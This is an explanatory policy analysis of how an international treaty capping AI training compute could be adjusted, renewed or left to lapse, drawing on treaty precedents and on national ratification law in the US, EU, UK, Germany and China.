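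Governments have rarely delegated power to make binding rules, and Guzman describes such delegations as "so rare and so modest". When governments do accept votes without an opt-out, they usually restrict the power in several ways at once.

The first restriction is on what the votes can cover. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust limits only on chemicals already in the treaty. The Security Council can act only to maintain international peace and security, so Guzman thinks it could hardly issue rules for banking services in general. But a broadly defined subject can be interpreted to cover more over time. Until 2001 the council's binding decisions had dealt with particular conflicts. After the attacks of 11 September it passed Resolution 1373, which ordered every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. A power to change one number in an AI treaty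 would be harder to stretch than a power to adopt "measures on AI risk".

A numerical range lets a government work out the worst result before it joins. Suppose the parties to the example treaty could at most double the cap each year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, they would need four annual votes to pass 10^25, which would give opponents time to organise or to show that the last increase did harm. But a limit on each step only slows the increase, and twenty votes could take the cap past 10^30. If the treaty also set a maximum of 10^25 and required ratification to go beyond it, Tomuschat's objection would be much weaker, because each parliament would have approved that maximum in advance.

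Many treaties also require the parties to seek consensus before they vote. Helfer, citing a 2005 article by Duncan Hollis, reports that the Montreal parties had adopted every adjustment up to then by consensus, which covers the first five of the seven meetings that adjusted the protocol. Governments may have accepted the voting rule partly because they expected never to lose a vote. Helfer considers it untested whether such procedures would work when states are fundamentally divided. States could easily be that divided over a higher training cap.

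The Montreal Protocol requires a separate majority in each group of states, but this does not protect a government that is outvoted within its own group. Drafters of an AI treaty could group states by how they expect to be affected, rather than by whether they have AI developers, but governments would then argue about which states belonged in each group.

Scientific assessment limits the reasons for a change. New findings can show that the same change would benefit all the parties, and Helfer argues that a vote then only speeds up what they would have done anyway. If the findings show that some countries would gain and others would lose, the assessment can't settle the conflict. An AI treaty would also need a rule for cases where the experts are unsure. Requiring a positive finding of safety before any increase would keep the old cap in place, while a duty only to "consider" the evidence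 would leave the majority free to raise it.

### Would a major power accept such a vote on a security matter?

The United States and China treat advanced AI partly as a matter of national security, and there are good reasons to doubt that either would let other countries outvote it. Several states that wanted nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan and Israel, stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and China joined only in 1992. Governments also withdraw their acceptance of outside authority when the stakes rise. In the 1990s Canada prepared a law that would let it board Spanish and Portuguese fishing boats in international waters. Guzman recounts that two days before adopting the law, Canada excluded disputes over such measures from its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

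Yet the major powers have accepted binding votes on security for eighty years, in the Security Council. A decision there needs the votes of nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, though by the council's practice an abstention does not count as a veto. Each of the five can therefore help bind the rest of the world without risk of being bound against its will. Resolution 1373, adopted unanimously less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks, shows what they gain. Helfer notes that its core provisions came from a treaty that only four states had ratified at the time, and the vote made them compulsory for all 191 UN members.

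Weighted votes can have a similar effect without the treaty naming any state. Certain amendments to the International Monetary Fund's charter bind every member, including those that voted against, once three-fifths of the members with 85% of the voting power approve. A member with more than 15% of the voting power can block such an amendment alone, and the United States has long held more than that.

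The parties to an AI treaty could likewise require both the United States and China to agree to any change to the cap. Neither would then have to fear that the other would assemble a majority to lower the cap against its wishes or to allow larger training runs that it considered dangerous. But disagreement between them would produce deadlock. By one count that Guzman cites, the Security Council adopted 477 resolutions under its binding powers between 1946 and the late 2000s, only 21 of them during the Cold War. In an AI treaty, deadlock would keep the existing cap in place. That would reassure opponents of a higher cap, but it would also prevent the parties from lowering the cap if a new training method made smaller runs dangerous.

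A veto for the two powers would not protect the 15 opponents if neither power was among them. Once the United States and China both wanted a cap of 10^25, the opponents would depend on the ordinary majority requirement and whatever outer limit the drafters had set. They could ask that changes also require the agreement of some states without AI developers, but each additional group with a veto would make the treaty harder to change in either direction.

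## How do national ratification rules interfere with automatic changes?

A laboratory may have to wait for its country's legislature to act before it can use a higher training cap, even if the United States and China both want the increase, the parties vote for it, and the treaty makes it binding on everyone without ratification.

National law determines both whether a government may accept a treaty change without asking parliament and whether the change alters what companies may lawfully do at home. The same change can be treated differently on each point. For example, an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds the United States internationally without a Senate vote, but American chemical companies follow the Clean Air Act and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules.

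### Who can accept a change for the United States?

An amendment that needs ratification normally requires the same US Senate approval as a new treaty, by two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, more than three years after it entered into force for other countries. By then, American companies already faced limits on making and importing HFCs, because Congress had ordered a phase-down by statute in December 2020.

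Presidents also conclude executive agreements, which do not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. These may rely on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A change made under a procedure already in a treaty does not need a new Senate vote, because the Senate accepted the procedure when it approved the treaty. The Senate did not vote on the Montreal adjustments, and President Biden extended New START in 2021 without a Senate vote because the treaty provided for an extension. Now that the Senate has approved Kigali, the parties can also adjust the HFC limits without further Senate consent.

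If the United States joined the example treaty in the same way, the president could vote on 1 January 2030 to raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP and accept the result. Senators who wanted a say in later increases would have to secure it when they approved the treaty.

### Conditions on the Senate's consent

The U.S. Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, according to Clinton (1997) in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The sixth condition, in the resolution published by the U.S. Senate (1997), requires an American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote yes or no on each proposal. The president must then submit any amendment the conference adopts to the Senate as a treaty.

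One negative vote defeats an amendment to the convention, and every country that votes for the amendment must ratify it before it takes effect. An American delegate who is not allowed to abstain must therefore either vote no and defeat the amendment, or vote yes and make its entry into force depend on the Senate. If all 100 senators voted, 34 of them could keep the amendment from taking effect anywhere.

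The condition covers only amendments adopted by an amendment conference, not technical changes made through the simplified procedure. It therefore did not require a Senate vote on the nerve agents that the parties added to Schedule 1 in 2019.

Another condition required the president to certify that nothing in the convention obliged the United States to weaken its own export controls. The Australia Group is an informal forum in which governments coordinate controls on chemical exports. If a member sought the group's approval for the view that the convention required lifting such controls, the president had to block the attempt. The Senate could similarly approve an AI treaty on condition that the president vote against any cap above 10^25 FLOP unless senators had agreed to it first.

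Such a condition might not restrain a president. Clinton promised to implement the 28 conditions but added that a condition could not change how the Constitution allocates authority. If a later president ignored a condition and voted for a higher cap, the other parties could probably still count the vote. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can invoke a violation of its internal law to invalidate its consent to a treaty only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

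### NRDC v. EPA

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered what effect a treaty body's decision has inside the United States. The dispute concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide for which the parties to the Montreal Protocol grant critical-use exemptions. According to the opinion, the United States asked in February 2003 for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked that November and called an extraordinary meeting for the following March, where they allowed 8,942 tonnes. No more than 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks.

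The parties also attached conditions. Each country was supposed to take its stocks into account and to take all feasible steps to minimise its use. In December 2004 EPA issued a rule that allowed the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the rule broke the parties' conditions in three ways:

- EPA had not subtracted existing stocks, which were probably at least as large as the whole American exemption for 2005.
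- It let other users draw on those stocks.
- It had not checked whether the country could manage with less than 8,942 tonnes.

EPA replied that it had kept to the quantities and that the rest of the decisions were "hortatory", meaning they encouraged governments without binding them.

NRDC first had to show that the rule could harm its members. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The court accepted that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, and let the case proceed. Someone who sued an American regulator over an AI training run would need comparable evidence, which would be much harder to produce for a catastrophe that has never happened.

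On 29 August 2006 the court ruled against NRDC. The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and NRDC argued that decisions made under the protocol therefore limited what EPA could do. The court held that the decisions were not law within the meaning of the act and that federal courts could not enforce them. EPA's rule therefore broke no American law, even if it was inconsistent with what the parties had agreed.

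The court chose this reading partly to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges did not decide whether Congress may do either. They thought it more plausible that the United States had made a continuing political commitment, which other governments could enforce by negotiation. As evidence, they noted that the parties had met again after EPA's rule took effect and had neither criticised the United States nor begun the protocol's non-compliance procedure.

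Judge Randolph, who wrote the opinion, compared the case to a hypothetical treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to save fuel without specifying how. If their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

The ruling is narrower than this example suggests. Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had expressly included adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol, but it did not rule on whether that definition is constitutional. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the holding was narrow and that the exemption decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words.

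A decision that American courts cannot enforce may still bind the United States internationally. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, questioned whether the decisions of international bodies are only political commitments. EPA continued to follow the parties' decisions even though courts could not enforce them. Nine years later it was still issuing annual rules to reflect the parties' consensus on critical uses, including one for 2016 (EPA, 2015).

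The methyl bromide decisions loosened a limit but attached conditions. EPA's rule gave American farmers the permission, but nobody could enforce the conditions in an American court. The same could happen if the parties to an AI treaty authorised one training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP on condition that the laboratory first passed safety tests. Unless Congress or a regulator had made the tests compulsory, opponents could not stop the run in an American court by citing the parties' decision.

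### A statute that follows the treaty in one direction

In 1990, Congress put its own limits on ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act, including an end to production of most CFCs by 2000 (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, 2015). If the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster schedule, EPA must issue rules to match it. This allowed the agency to stop allocating CFC allowances by 1996, the date the parties chose at Copenhagen, without a new statute.

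The act has no equivalent rule for a slower schedule. Under another part of the U.S. Code, "the more stringent provision shall govern" where the act and the protocol conflict. A vote to loosen the protocol therefore cannot let American companies exceed the act's limits, though a vote to tighten it does lead to tighter American rules.

For methyl bromide, the U.S. statute was at first stricter than the protocol. EPA listed the gas in 1993, and the act required production of a newly listed chemical to end within seven years of the following January, which meant by 2001. In September 1997 the Montreal parties set a deadline of 2005 for developed countries. The American deadline stayed at 2001 until October 1998, when Congress forbade EPA to end production before 2005 and told it to follow the protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", the date of the new statute. Because this provision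 fixes the schedule as of that date, later changes to the protocol do not alter it. The provision is still in the U.S. Code.

The Quito adjustment of November 2018, which let developed countries use new HCFCs to service existing fire-fighting equipment after 2020, was easier to apply in the United States. Congress had already added an exception for fire suppression to the Clean Air Act in 2011, so the protocol was the only obstacle, and once it was adjusted EPA could change its rules without new legislation. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2020) contains the resulting rule, which the agency signed on 19 December 2019. The adjustment also permitted HCFC solvents for making rocket engines, which the act did not exempt. EPA did not add that use to its rules and described the protocol's other uses as irrelevant to the American market.

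EPA then allowed much less than the protocol did. The protocol would have let the United States consume about 76 tonnes of HCFCs a year, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer. For 2020, EPA allocated 650 tonnes of one chemical and 200 of another, or roughly 17 weighted tonnes in total. American Pacific, a supplier of fire-extinguishing agents, argued for 2,014 tonnes of the first chemical. EPA refused because plentiful new supplies would discourage companies from recycling old stock before production ends in 2030.

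EPA could also make small exceptions to the statute. Because of construction delays, companies would finish installing about 33 large cooling units after the deadline of 1 January 2020. EPA let them fill the units with new HCFCs anyway, about 15 tonnes in all, relying on court rulings that allow exemptions where applying a statute strictly would achieve almost nothing. An AI regulator could hardly use that power to permit a training run five times larger than a cap set by Congress.

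Under American administrative law, rules normally take effect at least 30 days after publication so that companies have time to adjust, but an agency may skip the wait when a rule relieves a restriction. EPA followed this policy for its new HCFC allowances. A regulator with the power to raise a training cap could likewise let laboratories train up to the new cap on the day it acted.

### The European Union, Britain, Germany and China

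Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, sets the EU's position before a body created by an international agreement makes a decision with legal effect. The European Parliament must be informed but has no vote. This procedure does not apply to decisions that change the agreement's institutional framework. The Council could therefore approve an EU vote for a higher training cap by itself, but a change to the voting rule would need a fuller procedure.

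If the change were an amendment that needed ratification, the EU would have to conclude it under Article 218(6). This normally requires the European Parliament's consent where Parliament shares the power to legislate on the subject, as it does for most environmental rules and for trade within the single market. Whether Parliament can block an increase therefore also depends on whether the cap is in the treaty's text or in an annex that the parties can adjust.

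Most Council decisions of this kind need only a qualified majority, so a government that opposed the higher cap could be outvoted, and the EU would then support the increase. Under many environmental treaties, the EU casts as many votes as it has member states in the treaty. Under the same rule, it could cast 27 of the example treaty's 60 votes based on one Council decision. Member states would probably resist letting the EU vote for them on an AI cap, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to them.

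In the United Kingdom, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it. But section 25 of the act defines ratification as the deposit or delivery of a formal instrument or notice. Changes made by tacit acceptance escape this scrutiny because the government accepts them by letting the objection period run out, without delivering anything. Binding adjustments escape it too. If a higher cap on AI training needed explicit acceptance, the Commons could vote to delay it.

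Article 59(2) of Germany's Basic Law requires a federal statute for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern subjects of federal legislation. Germany rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations because of this requirement. Parliament can avoid the delay of passing a new statute by authorising the government in advance to put certain changes into effect by ordinance. Germany adopted the relaxed reporting rule for saxitoxin that way. Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, the authorising statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power, so the Bundestag could not authorise ministers to accept whatever training cap is set in future.

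German governments also have some room to develop a treaty without returning to parliament. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the government could agree to a new strategic concept for NATO without a statute, because the concept did not amend the treaty. The court warned that the government could not go beyond the programme that parliament had approved. Raising a training cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP under a clause that expressly allowed it would probably pass this test. A series of increases that made the cap irrelevant would be more open to dispute.

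China's 1990 law on concluding treaties gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that legislates between the congress's annual sessions, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. These include political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many others. Amendments follow the same procedure as the original treaty. The law does not expressly cover changes that take effect without ratification, so it leaves open whether the Standing Committee would have to approve a binding adjustment to a cap in a treaty it had ratified.

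Ratification rules may matter less in China than elsewhere. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally meets every two months and is unlikely to refuse a change that the Communist Party's leaders want. The leaders could also keep the domestic limit in a State Council regulation, as China does for ozone-depleting substances, and the State Council could then change it without new legislation.

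### One vote and three starting dates

Suppose the example treaty allows binding adjustments, and the United States, the EU and China all vote for the higher cap on 1 January 2030. The cap takes effect on 1 September, after the depositary's notice and a six-month delay. But all three wrote a limit of 10^24 FLOP into their own law when they joined. The table shows what must happen before a laboratory in each place can start a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

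| | Who decides how to vote | Who must change the domestic limit | When the run could begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, unless the Senate has attached a condition | Congress, with the president's signature | About February 2031 at the pace of the two American changes described above |
| European Union | The Council | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Probably 2031 or later |
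| China | The government, possibly with the Standing Committee's approval | The State Council, if the limit is in a regulation | 1 September 2030 |

The American date is an illustration. Congress changed the methyl bromide deadline 13 months after the parties' meeting, and EPA signed the HCFC rule 13 months after the Quito meeting. Allowing much larger AI models to be trained would be more contentious than either change. A bill would need a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If the bill failed, American laboratories would remain under the old cap indefinitely.

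The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to its entry into force in 2024. Changing one number should be quicker, and the EU could prepare for it by giving the Commission the power to make the change. The AI Act already does this for its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties. The Commission can change that threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. But Article 290 of the EU treaty reserves the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and a threshold that makes a training run illegal is harder to treat as non-essential than one that adds duties.

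Legislatures that are slow to approve a higher limit would face little pressure from abroad, because a country that keeps the old limit breaks no obligation. Only governments that wanted that country's laboratories to train larger models would have a reason to complain about the delay.

Domestic delay could therefore give opponents of a higher cap some protection that an opt-out does not. Most large AI developers work in a few countries, so a stalled bill in Washington would stop more of the new training than objections from 15 states without laboratories. But the protection would be uneven. In this example, Chinese laboratories would have five months to train models that were still illegal in the United States, and American companies would use this to press Congress for a quick vote. A government that expected such a gap might refuse to support the increase until its own law was ready.

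### Statutes that track the treaty's figure

A legislature can avoid the gap by writing its law to refer to the treaty's current limit. A statute could ban training runs above "the limit in force under the treaty" instead of above 10^24 FLOP. The domestic cap would then rise on the same day as the international one. Lawyers call this a dynamic or ambulatory reference. A static reference, like the methyl bromide provision of 1998, refers to the treaty text as it stood on a particular date.

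Governments already use dynamic references for technical rules. Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write merchant shipping regulations that refer to an international instrument as amended from time to time, which suits conventions like MARPOL that change often. The US Congress has also let an international body's decision loosen an American safety rule. A 2007 statute required older airline captains to fly with a younger pilot until ICAO dropped its own pairing requirement.

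In the United States, the main constitutional objection to a statute that tracked the treaty is that it would let a meeting of foreign governments change what Americans may lawfully do. The court avoided this objection in *NRDC v. EPA*. Defenders of the statute could answer that Congress chose to refer to the treaty and could repeal the reference, and that the Supreme Court has allowed laws to depend on later events in cases going back to 1813. Opponents could reply that the parties' vote would set a new rule rather than trigger one Congress had already written. The pilot statute fits the defenders' argument well, because Congress had specified the only change that ICAO's decision could cause. A clause that accepted any future training cap would be easier to attack.

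If the United States were one of the 15 countries that opposed an increase, a statute that tracks the treaty cap would raise the domestic cap against the government's wishes, even though the treaty would not require the country to allow larger runs. Congress could have the statute adopt only increases that the United States had voted for. It could also follow the Clean Air Act and track only decreases, but American laboratories would then need a new statute to use each higher cap.

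Criminal penalties create a further difficulty because people must be able to find out what the law forbids. A company should not have to search a treaty secretariat's documents to learn whether its training run is a crime. Governments can mostly meet this objection by publishing each new limit in an official journal before it applies. They would also have to publish any change in the method for counting FLOP.

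Some legislators might accept tracking if they had time to stop a particular increase. In the United States this safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot give one of its houses a veto over executive action. To block an increase, both houses would have to pass a measure and send it to the president to sign. A president who had just voted for the higher cap would be unlikely to sign it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

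A statute could instead let the domestic cap follow the treaty up to a maximum, such as 10^25 FLOP, and require new legislation beyond that. It could also let a regulator raise the domestic cap once the treaty allows it, but only after making findings the legislature requires, for example about the laboratory's security. EPA's treatment of HCFCs suggests that a regulator might permit much less than the treaty does. Court challenges to the regulator's decisions could also add delay.

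Countries would probably choose different maximums and different tests, so their laboratories could still start training under the higher cap at different times. The parties could narrow the gap by setting a long fixed delay, perhaps 18 months, between the vote and the date the higher cap takes effect. This would give each legislature time to act, but a country whose parliament had not finished by then would still have to wait.

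## What happens when a limit lapses unless it is renewed?

An expiry date can make a limit easier to accept. A government unsure about an AI halt risks less by joining one that will end in five years than one with no end date. But the date also strengthens the position of governments that want the limit raised or removed.

### Three defaults

A treaty needs a rule for what happens when its parties cannot agree. Drafters can choose among three:

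- Under a sunset default, the limit ends on a set date unless the parties renew it.
- Under automatic renewal, the limit continues for another term unless a party (or a set number of parties) objects before a deadline.
- A standing limit continues until the parties lift or change it.

The default determines which side can wait without losing. In the example treaty on AI training, 45 of the 60 parties want to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. If the cap is a standing limit and a change takes three-quarters of the votes, the supporters need all 45. If a single supporter drops out, the 15 opponents keep the old cap without doing anything, so each supporter can demand concessions from the other 44.

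Now suppose the cap is about to expire and renewal takes 40 votes. The 45 parties can refuse to renew it at 10^24 and offer the opponents a choice between a cap of 10^25 and no cap. Any 21 parties could make the same offer, since that is enough to block a renewal. The threat works only if the other parties believe the group would let the cap expire. A government may be bluffing if it worries about what its rivals would train without a cap.

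Automatic renewal gives a single state the most power if one objection can end the limit. But that state has to object openly, while a state that helps make a renewal conference fail can blame the others.

### The balloon ban of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed that for five years they would not launch projectiles and explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,1)*). The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration. It ended for all of them on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, so China, which had ratified late, was bound for less than ten months. Russia and Japan, both parties, were still at war with each other when the ban ended and signed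 a peace treaty the next day.

Governments did not meet to discuss a renewal until 1907. The Wright brothers had flown in 1903, and progress in aviation had made the great powers more cautious about giving up aircraft, according to an introduction reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. A newspaper report from that August, *Hague Peace Convention*, records that thirty governments supported Belgium's proposal to renew the ban, five opposed it and nine abstained. Germany supported it only on condition that everyone agreed, and France and Russia were among the opponents.

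The conference adopted a new declaration anyway, to last until the end of a third peace conference (FCDO, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910). The third conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force. Csapó counts only 20 parties, with Britain and the United States the only great powers among them (*World War I and the Appearance of Aerial Warfare*, 2015). France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all accepted the first ban, but none ratified the second.

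The expiry is only weakly connected to the air raids of the First World War. The Hague rules of that period stopped applying to a war once a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. Britain is not on the depositary's list of parties to the 1899 declaration, so even a permanent ban would have stopped applying when Britain entered the war in August 1914.

The expiry let governments reconsider the 1899 ban once they knew more about the weapon. When they first agreed to the ban, they were unsure how useful the weapon would be. In 1907, the states best placed to build aircraft could keep their freedom to use the weapon simply by not signing the renewal. Governments deciding whether to renew an AI halt would also know more than when they joined, including whose laboratories would gain most if it ended.

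### An e-commerce rule that 164 members wanted to extend

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed that for two years they would not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. They then extended this moratorium about every two years, according to ThePrint's *WTO meet concludes; no consensus on extension of e-commerce duty moratorium* (2026). Each extension needed consensus.

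The moratorium lapsed for the first time at the end of March 2026, when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The office of the American trade negotiator (USTR), one side in the dispute, said in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to an extension until 31 December 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a disagreement over how long the extension should last. The talks went on past midnight, and the chair said afterwards that "we ran out of time", according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

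If governments disagreed only about how long the moratorium should last, even those that wanted to keep it helped to end it. Automatic renewal would have prevented such an accidental lapse, because a member would have had to object to the moratorium itself to end it. It is unknown whether Brazil or Turkey would have objected.

No multilateral commitment now prevents such duties, according to the IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*. Members do not have to impose them, and a coalition has decided to go ahead with a separate agreement that bans them, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. This keeps the old rule in force within the coalition, where companies can still sell downloads duty-free. A coalition that kept its own cap on AI training after a global one lapsed would be in a weaker position, because it would still be exposed to models trained elsewhere.

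### One extension for New START, an indefinite one for the NPT

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws lessons for AI from how arms control and environmental treaties end. None of the treaties surveyed lists conditions under which its purpose would count as achieved and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly have rules for a state that wants to leave early, and some also have an end date.

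New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years. The two governments could extend it by up to five years, and in 2021 they extended it by all five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of not complying, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The clause allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. To keep the limits legally binding after 2026, they would have needed a new treaty, which in the United States would normally have gone to the Senate. Because the extension required both governments to agree, either could have let the limits lapse in 2021 by refusing.

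The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, had an initial term of 25 years. Article X required the parties to then hold a conference to decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. A decision by a majority of all parties would bind every party. The article did not include the option of ending the treaty immediately, and it had no provision for what would happen if no option won a majority.

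On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. They did not hold a vote, because more than 100 of the 178 had already publicly backed the proposal and the outcome was clear. The extension bound even the governments that would have preferred a shorter one, and no parliament had to ratify it, because each state had accepted the procedure when it joined.

Countries without nuclear weapons used the deadline to win regular reviews of the treaty and a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments adopted the test ban that year, but it has not entered into force. By then the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold a renewal, because they had made the extension permanent. A series of fixed extensions would have preserved that bargaining power, but would also have given the treaty's opponents repeated chances to end it.

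### Limits that renew themselves

The central Arctic fishing agreement keeps commercial fishing out of the high seas around the North Pole while scientists study the fish stocks. Its ten parties include the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. The agreement entered into force in June 2021 for 16 years. From 2037 it will continue for five years at a time unless a party objects, either at the last meeting of the term or in writing at least six months before the term ends.

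The rule keeps the agreement from lapsing because of a crowded agenda or a dispute over the length of an extension, but a party determined to fish can still end it for everyone with a single objection. The rule is untested because the first term has more than ten years left.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar rule. The treaty limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy until the end of 1936, and it would continue after that unless one of them gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the limits ended for all five countries two years later. In the meantime, every navy knew the limits would end and could plan its next ships accordingly.

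### When one party can bring a limit back

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the lifting of sanctions could lapse unless renewed, rather than the sanctions themselves. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN's sanctions, but any participant in the deal could start a 30-day countdown by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within those 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could normally veto new sanctions, but it could not use its veto to stop these from returning, because the veto could only block the resolution to keep them lifted.

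France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions on Iran. They had to act before their power to do so expired on 18 October. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called the result invalid, so the sanctions were formally restored but not every country complied. The United States had tried to use the same power in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, but most Council members no longer regarded it as a participant.

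The parties to an AI treaty could loosen a cap in the same way. They might raise it to 10^25 FLOP for two years, after which it would fall back to 10^24 unless 40 of the 60 parties voted to keep it higher. Any 21 parties could then restore the old cap by refusing. If a single party could restore it at any time, the 15 opponents would have a strong safeguard, but the 45 supporters might not accept it. A laboratory would be unlikely to spend a fortune on a long training run that one foreign government could make illegal halfway through. In either case, the old cap would apply only to later training.

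### Finke's five-year halt

Finke proposes a fixed term for an AI halt and a process for deciding what should follow it. He assumes that NATO's members and China agree to a cap on training compute, and that a few states outside the agreement have some ability to develop advanced AI. The cap would rise in steps when the parties' conditions were met.

The difficulty is that nobody yet knows what those conditions should be. Finke considers several candidates, including approval by a council of experts and tests in which paid attackers fail to make a model produce harmful output. He does not choose among them. His plan instead has the following steps:

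1. The cap takes effect for five years, and the parties set up a new organisation.
2. The organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. They must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. The parties decide whether to accept the conditions.
4. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

Finke borrowed this two-stage approach from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research and left binding limits for a later protocol. For AI, he would reverse the order, setting limits first and the rules for relaxing them later, because he thinks development is too fast to leave unrestricted during the research.

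Finke grades a fixed time limit on four criteria. It does well on verifiability, because anyone can check the date, and on precedent, because many treaties have one. He rates it medium on preserving national sovereignty. It does badly on accuracy, meaning whether the training limit would be relaxed only once the risks had been dealt with. Five years may pass without any progress on safety. Since Finke considers accuracy the most important of the four, a fixed date is a poor substitute for the conditions that the organisation is supposed to write.

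He also raises the practical objection that developers confident the agreement will not be renewed could spend its last years preparing for a burst of training. The parties might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Under a cap that covers only training runs, a company could keep buying chips and building data centres. With 100,000 H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would pass 10^24 FLOP within seven hours of the agreement's expiry and 10^25 within three days.

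These preparations could also make renewal less likely. A government whose companies had invested heavily in data centres to use after the halt would have more to lose by voting for another term. Finke notes that the expiry would also give interest groups a common date to focus their lobbying on.

Finke's plan gives governments that want the cap to end a stronger bargaining position. They can reject every set of conditions and then refuse an extension, while governments that want to keep the cap have to accept weaker conditions or let it lapse. Finke wants the parties themselves to approve the conditions because he expects some to be more worried about AI than others, and because an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that were too strict or too lax. If unanimous agreement is too unlikely, he suggests letting a chosen group of parties decide. That would prevent a single holdout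 from ending the cap, but the parties would first have to agree on the group's members.

The halt is not guaranteed to last the five years either, because a party could leave with four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke bases the four months on how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. A shorter notice period would let members react in time to stay ahead of that country, but the United States or China could also leave long before the renewal date.

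### Would 20 years be better?

ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. Its first phase consists of national laws and institutions that, if governments carry them out properly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The plan's summary contains no clause under which these measures would then expire, although the phase is sometimes described as a 20-year moratorium. A second phase would create international institutions to keep the controls from collapsing, and a third would develop the science needed to build advanced AI under human control.

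If drafters made the 20 years a fixed term, the halt would last that long without any renewal. A halt with five-year terms would need three renewals to last as long. If each had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three would succeed would be about 51%. Two-year extensions, like the one in Finke's proposal, would be much riskier if the parties had to keep repeating them. After the first five years they would need eight, and the chance that all eight would succeed would be about 17%. The 80% is only illustrative, and real renewals would not be independent, since a government that had renewed twice might find the third time easier.

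A long term would also make it less worthwhile to prepare for the limit's end, because chips bought in the second year would be obsolete by the twentieth. But governments would have to commit themselves for longer, and Finke expects their views on AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views on most subjects. He thinks governments that felt trapped would be more likely to break the agreement. A 20-year halt could therefore end through withdrawals or violations well before it was due to expire.

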